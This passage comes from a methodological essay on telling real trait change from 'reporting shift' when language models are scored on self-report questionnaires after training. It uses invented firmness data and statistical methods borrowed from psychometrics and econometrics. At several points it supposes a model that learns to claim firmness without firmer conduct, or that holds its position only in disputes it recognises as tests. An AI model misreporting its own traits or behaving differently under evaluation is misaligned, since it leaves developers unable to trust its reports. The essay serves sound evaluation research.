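| After training | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The economists' formula puts the true change between 4.0 − 3.3 = 0.7 and 4.4 − 2.7 = 1.7, which excludes the correct answer of zero. Monotonicity holds in both rows, but Bounding fails after training because the trained copy would still score 3.0 without the reporting shift, well outside the range from 4.0 to 4.4. The method assumes that people distort their answers because of what they think the researcher wants, so a clear enough signal in the other direction can reverse the distortion. A self-description fixed by training may not depend on what the model thinks the researcher wants.

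Stronger prompts wouldn't solve this. A model that treats the instruction as a request to play a character might answer 1 or 5 throughout, which would make the bounds run from −4 to 4. Firmness training may also make a model less responsive to hints about the expected answer, so a narrow range after training doesn't show that the reporting shift is small. The prompts are still useful for estimating how much of a score depends on what the model infers about the person asking, which is one possible part of δ.

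A limit on δ would be more credible if it came from a training experiment. The developer could train a copy only on self-descriptions, check that it gives way in disputes as often as before, and treat the rise in its score as the largest plausible reporting shift. This assumes that deliberate training on self-descriptions moves the answers at least as far as the original firmness training did as a side effect. It also requires a second measure, of how the copy behaves in disputes. In the invented example, the copy's score rose by 1.2 points, so the limit would be 1.2 and the true change in the original model could still be zero.

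## What several measures together can identify

With one questionnaire, the developer has one equation and two unknowns, so an obvious next step is to measure firmness in other ways. Suppose the developer adds two measures, B and C, to the original questionnaire, A. B is a questionnaire that asks about the same things in different words. For C, the developer stages disputes in which a user objects without giving a reason. Human raters who don't know which checkpoint they are reading then score the model's conduct from 1 (gives way at once) to 5 (holds its position throughout). In this invented example, A rises by 1.2 points after training, B by 1.0 and C by 0.3.

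Any observed measure of a trait is an indicator. With J indicators, the equation for one score becomes J equations:

Yⱼ = αⱼ + λⱼη + δⱼZ + εⱼ, for j = 1, 2, …, J

All the indicators depend on the same firmness η, but each has its own loading λⱼ and its own reporting shift δⱼ. The expected change in indicator j is therefore λⱼτ + δⱼ.

Suppose the loadings of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.6. If an indicator had no reporting shift, dividing its change by its loading would give the change in firmness. The result is 1.2 for A, 1.0 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 for B and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 for C. The estimates from the two questionnaires nearly agree, and the estimate from the behavioural measure is less than half of either.

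### Where the loadings come from

With A's loading set to 1 as before, Fu and Green give two ways to estimate the others. One way uses the training as an instrument, meaning a variable that moves the trait and is unrelated to the measurement errors:

λⱼ = Cov(Z, Yⱼ) / Cov(Z, Y₁)

Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Here the ratio is the change in indicator j divided by the change in A. It equals the loading if training changed firmness and the exclusion condition holds for both indicators, meaning that neither has a reporting shift.

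The developer doubts the exclusion condition. This method would put B's loading at 1.0 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83 and C's at 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. Dividing the changes by these loadings gives 1.2 for every indicator. The indicators would agree whatever the results, because the method sets each loading to make its indicator match A.

The other way uses a third indicator, k, and doesn't involve the training:

λⱼ = Cov(Yₖ, Yⱼ) / Cov(Yₖ, Y₁)

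If the errors are unrelated, the covariance in the numerator is λₖλⱼVar(η) and the one in the denominator is λₖVar(η), where Var(η) is the variance of firmness across models. The ratio is therefore λⱼ. Suppose the developer gives all three measures to a group of untrained models and finds covariances of 0.45 between A and B, 0.30 between A and C, and 0.27 between B and C. B's loading is then 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9, and C's is 0.27 ÷ 0.45 = 0.6.

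This method requires that models differ in firmness and that the third indicator's errors be unrelated to those of the other two. The second condition is doubtful for C's loading, because the formula uses the covariance between the two questionnaires, A and B, and some models may describe themselves flatteringly on any questionnaire. If that adds 0.15 to the covariance, C's estimated loading falls to 0.27 ÷ 0.60 = 0.45, and the change it implies rises from 0.5 to 0.67. B's loading is safer because its formula uses only covariances with C. A second behavioural measure could replace B in estimating C's loading, provided the two behavioural measures don't share errors.

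The developer should also leave trained models out of this calculation. If half the models in the group had received the firmness training, C's estimated loading would drop from 0.6 to 0.46, because A and B rise together after training and part of that rise may be reporting shift. Landy, Zorzetto and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models*, recommend fitting the measurement model to untreated subjects for a related reason. They study traits inferred from many measurements, such as the processes behind a tumour's mutations. When researchers fit the model to everyone, one subject's treatment can alter another's trait estimate. Loadings from untrained models apply to a trained model only if training has not changed the loadings, which needs a separate check.

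### Why more indicators don't settle it

Even with known loadings, the three changes give three equations with four unknowns: τ and the three reporting shifts. A fourth indicator would add an equation but also another reporting shift.

The proof that this never works out is short. Take any values of τ and the shifts that fit the data. Add some number c to τ, and subtract λⱼc from each δⱼ. The expected change in indicator j is then:

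λⱼ(τ + c) + (δⱼ − λⱼc) = λⱼτ + δⱼ

The c cancels out, both here and in every individual score, because the points added by raising a trained model's firmness by c equal the points subtracted from each indicator. Averages, variances and covariances all stay the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. The table shows four of the many solutions for the firmness results.

| True change τ | Shift in A | Shift in B | Shift in C |
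|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1.11 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.42 |

Designers of educational and psychological tests have the same difficulty when two groups score differently, because the groups may differ in the trait or the items may favour one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the same substitution for yes-or-no items. Citing an earlier theorem, they add that it is the only source of ambiguity in their model when there are at least three items and both groups are large. The developer therefore needs just one more number, either τ or any one of the shifts, to work out all the others.

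The data do show how far the indicators disagree. In every row of the table, the shift divided by the loading is 0.7 higher for A than for C. Unless sampling error explains the gap, at least one of the two has a reporting shift.

### One untargeted indicator

The missing number has to come from outside the data. The simplest case is an untargeted indicator, one for which the developer has good reason to believe that the reporting shift is zero. If C is untargeted, then:

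τ = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

δ for A = 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

δ for B = 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The model has become firmer, but more than half of the rise on each questionnaire comes from reporting shift. An untargeted indicator can separate real change from reporting shift even if it is noisier than the questionnaires, because adding more disputes reduces the noise.

C may still be targeted, even though the raters didn't know which checkpoint they were reading. The model may recognise staged disputes as tests and hold its position only in them. If that adds 0.1 points to C, the true change is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 instead of 0.5.

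Dividing by a small loading makes such an error larger. With a loading of 0.2, a reporting shift of 0.1 points would put the estimate off by 0.5. *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) warns of the same problem in causal inference, where a slight violation of the exclusion condition can badly distort an estimate that rests on a weak instrument. So a behavioural measure that barely responds to firmness is a poor choice, even if its reporting shift is probably small.

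A developer who can't claim that any shift is exactly zero can still combine limits on several shifts. The earlier limits on A's shift imply that τ is between 0.3 and 1.2. If C's shift is between −0.12 and 0.18, then τ is between 0.2 and 0.7. If both sets of limits are correct, τ is between 0.3 and 0.7, a narrower range than either indicator gives alone.

### The median rule

If the developer believes that most of the indicators are untargeted but doesn't know which, a result from genetics seems to help. To find out whether body weight raises blood pressure, epidemiologists compare people with different versions of genes that influence weight. A gene's effect on blood pressure is its effect on weight times the effect of weight on blood pressure, plus any direct effect that bypasses weight. The developer's equation has the same form, with the gene's effect on weight as the loading, the direct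 effect as the reporting shift, and the effect of weight on blood pressure as τ.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments*, proved that researchers can recover the effect of interest if fewer than half of the genes have a direct effect, even without knowing which ones do. The 2024 review by Kang and colleagues gives a short version of the argument. In terms of firmness, it goes like this:

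1. Suppose that two values, τ and τ′, both fit the data, and that each leaves more than half of the indicators with no reporting shift.
2. Two majorities of the same set must have at least one member in common.
3. For that indicator, the change equals λτ and also λτ′.
4. Its loading isn't zero, so τ = τ′.

The usual estimate under this assumption is the median of the implied changes, which the review credits to Han (2008). Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, illustrate it with ten genes, four of which have direct effects. With unlimited data, the other six all imply the same value, so the median equals that value. The four genes with direct effects would distort an ordinary average however much data there was.

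For the firmness results, the median of 0.5, 1.11 and 1.2 is 1.11. If C is the untargeted indicator, this is more than twice the true change. The error doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption fails when two of the three indicators have reporting shifts. Those two are the questionnaires, so the median is a questionnaire's value rather than the behavioural measure's.

The result also depends on which indicators the developer included, even though that choice doesn't change the model. Adding ten more rewordings of the questionnaire would probably keep the median near 1.1 or 1.2, but adding two more behavioural measures that implied 0.45 and 0.55 would lower it to 0.55.

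Statisticians have proposed several refinements, but none of them rescues the estimate here:

- **Weighting by precision.** Bowden and colleagues give more weight to ratios that the data estimate precisely. If the three changes have equal standard errors, the questionnaires get more weight because of their higher loadings, and the estimate rises to 1.14.
- **The smallest total shift.** Chen and colleagues choose the solution in which the absolute shifts have the smallest sum. This again gives 1.11, with a total of 0.46 points, compared with 1.25 points if τ is 0.5.
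- **The largest group that agrees.** The 2024 review also describes a plurality rule, under which the untargeted indicators need only outnumber any other group that implies a common value. A and B are still the largest such group, if sampling error explains the small gap between them.
- **Shifts unrelated to loadings.** A method called MR-Egger regression allows every indicator to have a shift, provided the shifts are unrelated to the loadings. It fits a line to the changes plotted against the loadings and takes its slope as τ. With equal weights, the slope is about 2.3, nearly twice the change on any indicator, because the indicators with the highest loadings appear to have the largest shifts.

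Chen and colleagues point out that it makes sense to assume most items are sound in educational testing, where examiners look for a few unfair questions and remove them. That assumption is much less justified after targeted training, because a model that has learned to describe itself as firm can score higher on every item at once.

Adding one more behavioural measure may only produce a tie. In an example from the 2014 paper by Kang and colleagues, two instruments imply an effect of 1 and two others imply an effect of 2. If up to half of the instruments may be invalid, both answers remain possible. A developer whose two questionnaires support one answer and whose two behavioural measures support another would have to argue about which kind of measure training is likely to have shifted.

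### Testing whether the indicators agree

If training affects the indicators only through firmness, the implied changes must be equal apart from sampling error. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, turned this requirement into a formal test:

change in Yᵢ ÷ λᵢ = change in Yⱼ ÷ λⱼ, for every pair of indicators

If the change in each firmness indicator has a standard error of 0.1, the changes implied by A and C differ by 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.19. This ignores uncertainty in the loadings, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference. The changes implied by A and B differ by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.15, so a developer with only the two questionnaires would have found no conflict.

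The requirement applies to anything related to the trait, not only to treatments. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested the Satisfaction with Life Scale on 12,135 people, comparing those who died within four years with those who survived. Earlier factor analyses had suggested that a single trait explained much of the variation in answers to the scale's five items. In a previous study of the same survey, high ratings on four of the items were associated with a 15 to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth item, which asks whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, had practically no relationship with mortality. The test rejected the idea that all five items were related to mortality only through one underlying trait. If that idea were true, the probability of so large a discrepancy arising by chance would be about 1 in 90 billion.

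A second version of the test doesn't require loadings, but it does require at least three groups. If all the effects occur through one trait, the ratio between the changes in two indicators must be the same for every treatment. Suppose the developer also trains a copy of the model only on firm behaviour, and A rises by 0.1 points and C by 0.6. A then rises one sixth as much as C, whereas after the original training it rose four times as much. A single trait can't produce both ratios unless at least one indicator has a reporting shift.

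Fu and Green use the same principle when they can estimate a loading in more than one way, which statisticians call overidentification. They reanalyse a canvassing experiment that included a full and a shortened conversation about immigrants and measured both attitudes and policy views. For the full conversation, the shortened one and people's earlier attitudes, the effect on the policy scale was 1.5 to 1.7 times the effect on the attitude scale. A single trait would produce similar ratios like these, but the shortened conversation's effects were too small and uncertain for a severe test.

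#### What rejection and passing mean

Rejection shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. A or C may have a reporting shift. The loadings may be wrong because the questionnaires share errors. Firmness may also be more than one trait. If the questionnaires ask mostly about refusals and the staged disputes are mostly about facts, training that affects only refusals would make A and C disagree without any reporting shift. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't conclude that the life satisfaction scale is bad, since it may still cover several things worth measuring.

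Passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose every reporting shift is proportional to its indicator's loading, so that δⱼ = kλⱼ for some number k. The implied change is then:

(λⱼτ + kλⱼ) ÷ λⱼ = τ + k

The indicators are all consistent with one another, but each is off by k. With k = 1.2 and τ = 0, a model that is no firmer than before would pass perfectly.

Shifts roughly proportional to the loadings are plausible for questionnaires. An item that asks directly about holding one's position has a high loading and closely resembles the self-descriptions a model might pick up in training. An item only loosely related to firmness has a low loading and less resemblance. If C is untargeted, the shifts in A and B are 0.70 and 0.61 times their loadings, so the two questionnaires give nearly the same wrong answer. The test is more informative when the indicators are likely to shift differently,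 as a questionnaire and a set of staged disputes are.

### Errors that questionnaires share

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, a systematic way to look for shared errors. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. A developer could measure firmness and warmth across a group of models, using both a questionnaire and rated behaviour for each trait. The correlations below are invented.

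| Pair of measures | Trait | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness questionnaire and firmness behaviour | Same | Different | .30 |
| Firmness questionnaire and warmth questionnaire | Different | Same | .60 |
| Firmness behaviour and warmth behaviour | Different | Same | .15 |
| Firmness questionnaire and warmth behaviour | Different | Different | .05 |

Two methods that measure the same trait should correlate, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. The correlation of .30 offers some support for this. Measures of the same trait should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits, even when the different traits share a method. The questionnaires fail this second test, called discriminant validity, because they correlate with each other at .60. A model's firmness score therefore predicts its warmth score better than it predicts its conduct in disputes.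 Some models may choose flattering answers whatever the item asks. This is more likely than a real link between firmness and warmth, because such a link should also make the two behavioural ratings correlate, and they hardly do.

Agreement between two questionnaires is poor evidence that either measures firmness. Fu and Green advise measuring a trait in different ways so that the errors are less closely related. The developer in the firmness example would learn more from measuring a second kind of behaviour than from using questionnaire B.

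The same design can reveal one kind of reporting shift. Suppose the developer trains a model for firmness, and its score on the warmth questionnaire rises by 0.4 points while raters see no change in its warmth. The training has probably made the model's answers more flattering in general. If that affects both questionnaires equally, 0.4 of A's 1.2 points are reporting shift, which leaves 0.8 points to explain.

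Those 0.8 points may still contain a large reporting shift. A model that has learned specifically to call itself firm would not be expected to call itself warmer too, so the warmth questionnaire would not detect the shift. Measuring other traits works well for detecting a change in response style, a tendency to choose certain answers regardless of an item's content. It can't replace measuring the trained trait with a measure that training did not target.

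### What counts as a respondent

In a study of people, each person contributes one score per indicator, and the covariances come from differences between people. A developer who trains one model has only one respondent, measured at two checkpoints. The 30 answers to each item don't count as 30 respondents, because the model's firmness is the same each time and only the noise varies. The loadings therefore have to come from another source, and what they mean depends on which source is used.

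**Different models** are the closest equivalent to different people. They vary in firmness and in how they describe themselves, but there are few of them, and many have similar training data. With 25 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, which makes ratios of covariances very imprecise. A more basic problem is that the measures may have no trait in common, as seemed to be the case with Contreras's rating items and scenarios. If the same is true of firmness, the covariance of A and C is close to zero, and the formula for B's loading divides one number near zero by another. Expressing C's change in questionnaire points would then make little sense.

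**Training seeds** are the random starting values that determine, for example, the order in which a model sees its training examples. A developer can repeat the original post-training with 40 seeds to obtain 40 versions of one model. These versions are better matched to the model being studied than unrelated models are, but they may differ so little in firmness that the covariances are mostly noise.

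**Personas**, such as the biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues used, are easy to produce and can differ as much as the developer likes. A persona described as a stubborn judge may well score high on A, B and C, but the covariances then reflect how the model portrays firm and yielding people. Telling the model to play someone stubborn changes its self-description and conduct together, so C's loading could be much higher than it would be across models without personas.

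A developer can also create variation with prompts, for instance by putting different conversations before the measures. This mostly changes the model's temporary state, and a loading estimated from temporary changes may not hold for lasting ones. Some prompts also contain hints about how to answer, which would affect both questionnaires and produce the shared errors that the method has to exclude.

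The choice of unit also matters when estimating the effect of training. The standard error of 0.1 on the questionnaire change applies to one trained model and doesn't include variation between training runs. To measure that variation, the developer has to repeat the training with several seeds. If the change in A had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across runs, a single run would be a poor guide to the method's effect, however many samples the developer took from it.

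A developer with one trained model can try a range of loadings. If C is untargeted and its loading is between 0.4 and 0.8, the true change is between 0.38 and 0.75 questionnaire points, and A's reporting shift is between 0.45 and 0.82. Under these assumptions, A overstates the change at every loading in the range.

The developer can also find the true change without the loadings by measuring firmness in C's units. If C is untargeted, the true change is 0.3 rating points. The developer needs loadings only to work out how much of the questionnaire's 1.2-point rise that change accounts for.

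## Testing whether the items still measure the same thing after training

The calculations with several measures applied loadings from untrained models to a trained one, which works only if training doesn't change the loadings. Researchers can partly check this by looking at the questionnaire's individual items instead of the total score.

Before training, the expected answer to item j is αⱼ + λⱼη, where αⱼ is the item's intercept, the answer of a model with zero firmness. After training, the intercept and the loading may have new values, α′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ. If firmness rises from η₀ to η₀ + τ, the expected answer changes by:

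λⱼτ + (α′ⱼ − αⱼ) + (λ′ⱼ − λⱼ)(η₀ + τ)

Only the first term comes from the change in firmness. The other two make up the item's reporting shift.

The item "When a user objects without giving a reason, I tend to keep my answer" rose from 3.2 to 4.5 in the invented results. Suppose the original model's firmness is set to zero, the item's loading is 1, and firmness truly rose by 0.5. If the intercept and loading stayed the same, the answer would be 3.7. It would reach 4.5 if the intercept also rose from 3.2 to 4.0, or if the loading rose from 1 to 2.6.

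These two explanations lead to different answers for other models. Suppose the same training made a second copy less firm by 0.5, so its answer should fall to 2.7. It would answer 3.5 with the higher intercept, again 0.8 too high, but 1.9 with the higher loading, 0.8 too low. A changed intercept adds the same error to every model's answer, whereas a changed loading exaggerates or shrinks the differences between models.

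### Three levels of invariance

Items have measurement invariance if they relate to the trait in the same way before and after training. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard test, which fits a series of increasingly strict statistical models to the answers. The test needs many respondents in each condition, for example several dozen language models, each with a checkpoint from before training and one from after.

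1. **Configural invariance** means that the same items measure the same trait in both conditions. The researcher fits the model separately to each and checks that it describes the answers acceptably. It would fail if the firmness items formed one group before training but split afterwards into items about facts and items about refusals.
2. **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. The researcher forces them to be equal and looks at how much worse the model fits. A common rule accepts the restriction if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, drops by no more than about 0.01.
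3. **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are equal too, which the researcher tests in the same way.

Leitgöb and colleagues explain which comparisons each level allows. Configural invariance alone allows none. Metric invariance allows researchers to compare how the trait varies with something else, such as model size. Comparing average levels of the trait, as the developer wants to do, requires scalar invariance.

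The levels roughly match the kinds of change that organisational and health researchers distinguish. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) treats a changed pattern of loadings as reconceptualisation (gamma change), changed loading values as reprioritisation, and changed intercepts as recalibration (beta change).

Treating a shift in an item's intercept as a change in the model's standard is an interpretation. If training teaches a model to endorse one particular sentence, that item's intercept rises even though the model's standard for firmness hasn't changed. Sébille and colleagues likewise warn that when the score and the trait change differently, researchers must rule out other explanations before concluding that response shift has occurred.

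Full invariance is rare in survey data, so some methodologists settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two items keep the same loadings and intercepts and the rest may change. Leitgöb and colleagues report that this was insufficient in a few studies but worked under various conditions in more recent simulations. For a trained model, a comparison based on partial invariance depends on whether the items that appear stable really are.

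### Why a common shift passes

Invariance tests compare items with one another, so they can't detect shifts proportional to the items' loadings, which look exactly like a change in firmness. The test of whether several indicators agree has the same limitation. A model that has learned to call itself firm could therefore pass all three levels of invariance, and the whole rise in its scores would count as a rise in firmness.

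Hammas, Sébille and colleagues (2020) face the same limitation when they compare groups of patients in *How to Investigate the Effects of Groups on Changes*. When they let every item differ between two groups, they have to fix the groups' difference in the trait at zero, because the answers can't determine both the item differences and the trait difference. To estimate the trait difference, they have to assume that at least some items work the same way in both groups.

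*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* gives an example from the SF-36, a health questionnaire. One item asks whether patients cut down the time they spent on work or other activities. After treatment, patients reported fewer limitations on this item than their answers to the other items in its group predicted, so the analysis flagged a response shift. If patients had become equally lenient on every item in the group, the analysis would have counted the change as better health.

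A shift in most of the items can be worse than a shift in all of them, for the same reason that the median rule failed. If four items have equal loadings and training raises the scores on three of them equally without changing firmness, an analysis that assumes as few faulty items as possible will set aside the fourth, the only accurate one.

### The then-test

Howard's remedy for response shift, known as the then-test, is to ask people after a course to rate how they were before it. Suppose someone rates their patience 3 before a course and 4 after it, but afterward rates their earlier patience as 2. The corrected change is 4 − 2 = 2, and the difference between the two ratings of the earlier state, 3 − 2 = 1, measures the recalibration.

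The then-test assumes that people use the same standard for both ratings they give after the course and remember their earlier state accurately. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud while they answered seven quality-of-life questions before and after radiotherapy. The patients' standards of comparison differed more often between the posttest and the then-test (83 times) than between the pretest and the posttest (70 times). One woman rated her current quality of life 3, comparing it with her life before cancer, and then rated the weeks before treatment 7, comparing them with the present.

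The patients' memories were no more reliable. They referred to the same period as they had at the pretest and described their condition similarly in only 60 of 162 answers. Then-test ratings may also reflect people's wish to justify their effort, or their theories about how much they must have improved. The correction is sometimes too small to matter. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of medical students, using then-test ratings instead of real pretest ratings changed the estimated gain in performance by only about 3%.

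### Anchoring vignettes

In another design, respondents rate fixed cases as well as themselves. For example, each respondent rates their own health and then that of several people described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same texts, differences in the vignette ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* applies the idea to personality questionnaires, using three vignettes that describe a low, a medium and a high level of a trait. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position relative to the same respondent's ratings of the vignettes. A self-rating below the lowest vignette becomes 1, one equal to the lowest becomes 2, one between the lowest and the medium becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a self-rating above the highest. The procedure becomes ambiguous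 when respondents give two vignettes the same rating or rank them in an unexpected order.

The method requires two assumptions, which *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* takes from its developers, King and colleagues. The first, response consistency, is that respondents use the scale the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand the level described in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

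Neither assumption is safe. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared older adults' ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that both assumptions failed between countries. The two can also conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which used vignettes to look for response shift over time, explains that detailed descriptions help patients understand a case in the same way but also make the person described less like the patient, who may then judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves.

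### Giving both checkpoints the same transcripts

Testing language models avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer can show both checkpoints the same conversations and neither has to remember anything. The nearest existing method for models seems to be in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), which uses a fixed statement for each point on a rating scale. For satisfaction, the statements range from a frustrated user's complaint to a delighted user's praise. These statements define the points on the scale, but they don't test whether a model's own standard has changed. The two designs below are untested proposals.

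The first method adapts anchoring vignettes. The developer prepares transcripts of three unnamed assistants that keep their answers in 20%, 50% and 80% of disputes, then asks each checkpoint to rate the assistants' firmness and its own. The table shows invented results for the original model and two copies that were trained differently. Neither kind of training changed how often the model gives way.

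| Checkpoint | 20% assistant | 50% assistant | 80% assistant | Itself | Adjusted score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After, with a lower standard | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After, with a learned claim | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The adjustment works for the copy with a lower standard. Its ratings of itself and the three assistants all rose, so its adjusted score stayed at 4. The adjustment fails for the copy that learned to call itself firm, because that copy judges other assistants just as the original model did. Response consistency no longer holds, and the adjustment makes the false claim look like a large improvement.

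The transcripts could also reveal gamma change if the developer includes disputes in which the user makes a good argument. If an earlier checkpoint rates an assistant as less firm for accepting the argument and a later checkpoint does not, training has changed what the model counts as firmness.

The second proposal adapts the then-test. The developer collects disputes from both checkpoints, removes anything that identifies the assistant, and has both checkpoints rate both sets on the firmness items, reworded in the third person. In another invented case, the self-ratings are 3.0 and 4.2 as before, and the ratings of the transcripts are:

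| Rater | Original model's disputes | Trained model's disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Trained checkpoint | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The trained checkpoint rates the same disputes 0.4 points higher than the original does, which suggests it applies a lower standard. Both checkpoints rate the trained model's disputes 0.5 points higher than the original's, which suggests firmer conduct. The remaining 0.3 points of the 1.2-point rise are the gap between the trained checkpoint's self-rating (4.2) and its rating of its own conduct when that conduct isn't identified as its own (3.9). The original checkpoint had no such gap, so the change to the third person probably didn't create it.

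This design can detect a learned claim because it adds a sample of behaviour, but it has the weaknesses of any behavioural sample. The model may hold its position only in staged disputes. The trained checkpoint may also recognise its own style and rate it more favourably, which would make part of the learned claim look like actual behaviour. Adding human raters would help to reveal this bias.

### When training changes what the items have in common

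*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of invariance across training so far. It builds on an earlier study in which the same group gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for humans. The models differed mainly along one dimension, which was how far they described themselves as having experiences. A new analysis of those answers split this dimension in two, and the group wrote a questionnaire to test the split.

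The questionnaire has 24 items on each of two scales. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, flaws and risky ambitions, with items such as "I am tense" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions." Scale B covers a warm and meaningful inner life, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy." A model scores between 0 and 1 on each scale.

To make sure the scales didn't depend on particular sentences, Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three forms of the questionnaire. The first used items from existing questionnaires, the second paraphrased them, and the third described other signs of the same feature. For instance, "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me" became "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason". Among 41 models, scores on the same scale correlated at .84 across forms, compared with .27 for different scales. The final version uses the best wording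 of each item.

They then gave this version to 206 open-weight models. The sample included 67 usable pairs, each made up of a base checkpoint with only pretraining and a post-trained version of the same model. Scores on Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the average change was positive for all 11 developers. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that post-training installs a warm self-portrait.

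Claims to distress changed much more selectively. Scale A rose by only .04 on average, but individual pairs changed by as much as +.41 and −.39. Larger post-trained models made fewer such claims (a correlation of −.42 with size), while size made little difference among base models (+.11). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and say it should be confirmed with new models.

Many models that deny distress can still describe it. In the first group of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when simulating a typical person. This is a bad sign for anchoring transcripts because it suggests that models can apply different rules to themselves and to others.

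#### Two dimensions that separate after post-training

In the post-trained models, the items formed two groups that matched the two scales. In the base models, they formed a single group, so models that scored higher on distress also tended to score higher on warmth. The formal test rejected metric invariance, mainly because the loadings on scale A were weaker in the base models (averaging .61, compared with .70 after post-training). The loadings on scale B were nearly equal, at .65 and .64.

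Plisiecki and colleagues take this as evidence that their measurements of B are comparable before and after post-training. By the standards Leitgöb and colleagues describe, comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Even equal intercepts couldn't rule out a shift common to all the B items. The result is still good evidence that post-training makes models describe themselves more warmly, which is all Plisiecki and colleagues claim. They call the answers "training-shaped response policies" and draw no conclusions about experience.

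Base models can't follow the chat format, so the researchers restricted them to the numbers on the scale, while most post-trained models answered in chat. The difference between the checkpoints in a pair therefore also includes the effect of the change in format.

A single before-and-after score would hide most of these findings. The table applies an invented contentment score, the average of scale B and reverse-scored scale A, to two real pairs from the study.

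| Model | A before → after | B before → after | Contentment before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | .47 → .08 | .49 → .47 | .51 → .70 |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | .48 → .48 | .37 → .75 | .45 → .64 |

Both models' combined scores rose by about .19, but the first model stopped claiming distress, while the second started claiming warmth. A researcher who saw only the combined scores would think post-training had changed both models in the same way.

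The developer in the firmness example is in a better position. Both checkpoints have already been through general post-training, so the items may relate to one another in much the same way in both. But the study shows that training can change what a set of items has in common, and the developer should therefore at least compare the changes item by item.

### Response styles

Leniency and learned claims depend on what an item says. A response style, such as agreeing with every statement, doesn't. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with reverse-worded items. On a scale from 1 to 5, with F as the average rating of the ordinary items and R as the average rating of the reverse-worded items before any reversal, they estimate:

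trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

A firm model rates the ordinary items (F) high and the reverse-worded items (R) low, which raises F − R, while a model that agrees with everything rates both high, which raises F + R.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who rated the ordinary items high tended to rate the reverse-worded items low, with correlations between −.69 and −.82 depending on the trait. The models' correlations were between +.61 and +.81. A correlation ρ implies that bias accounts for (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 of the variation between respondents, or 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people.

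This also explains why questionnaires can look reliable when models take them. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the items agreed with one another less as the share of reversed items approached half (a correlation of −.95). Reliability coefficients reached .85 to .96 on tests with few or no reversed items, but the agreement practically disappeared on balanced tests. The tasks had the same problem, because some models preferred an option for its label or position. A developer who tests firmness with multiple-choice scenarios should therefore vary the label and position of the firm option.

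Model size made little difference among the 46 open models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Ten proprietary models from spring 2026 were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* finds that profiles contain stable information specific to each model. This sounds more favourable, but it is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' results, because the biases they measured were also stable within models.

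A stable bias matters less when comparing scores over time, because it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. A bias that changes with training doesn't cancel unless the items are balanced. In the invented firmness results, F rises from 3.05 to 4.3 and R falls from 3.05 to 1.9, so the estimated bias rises only from 0.05 to 0.10, while the trait estimate rises from 3.0 to 4.2. A general increase in agreement therefore can't explain the developer's result. The model could still have learned only to say that it is firm, which would raise the trait estimate just as real firmness would.

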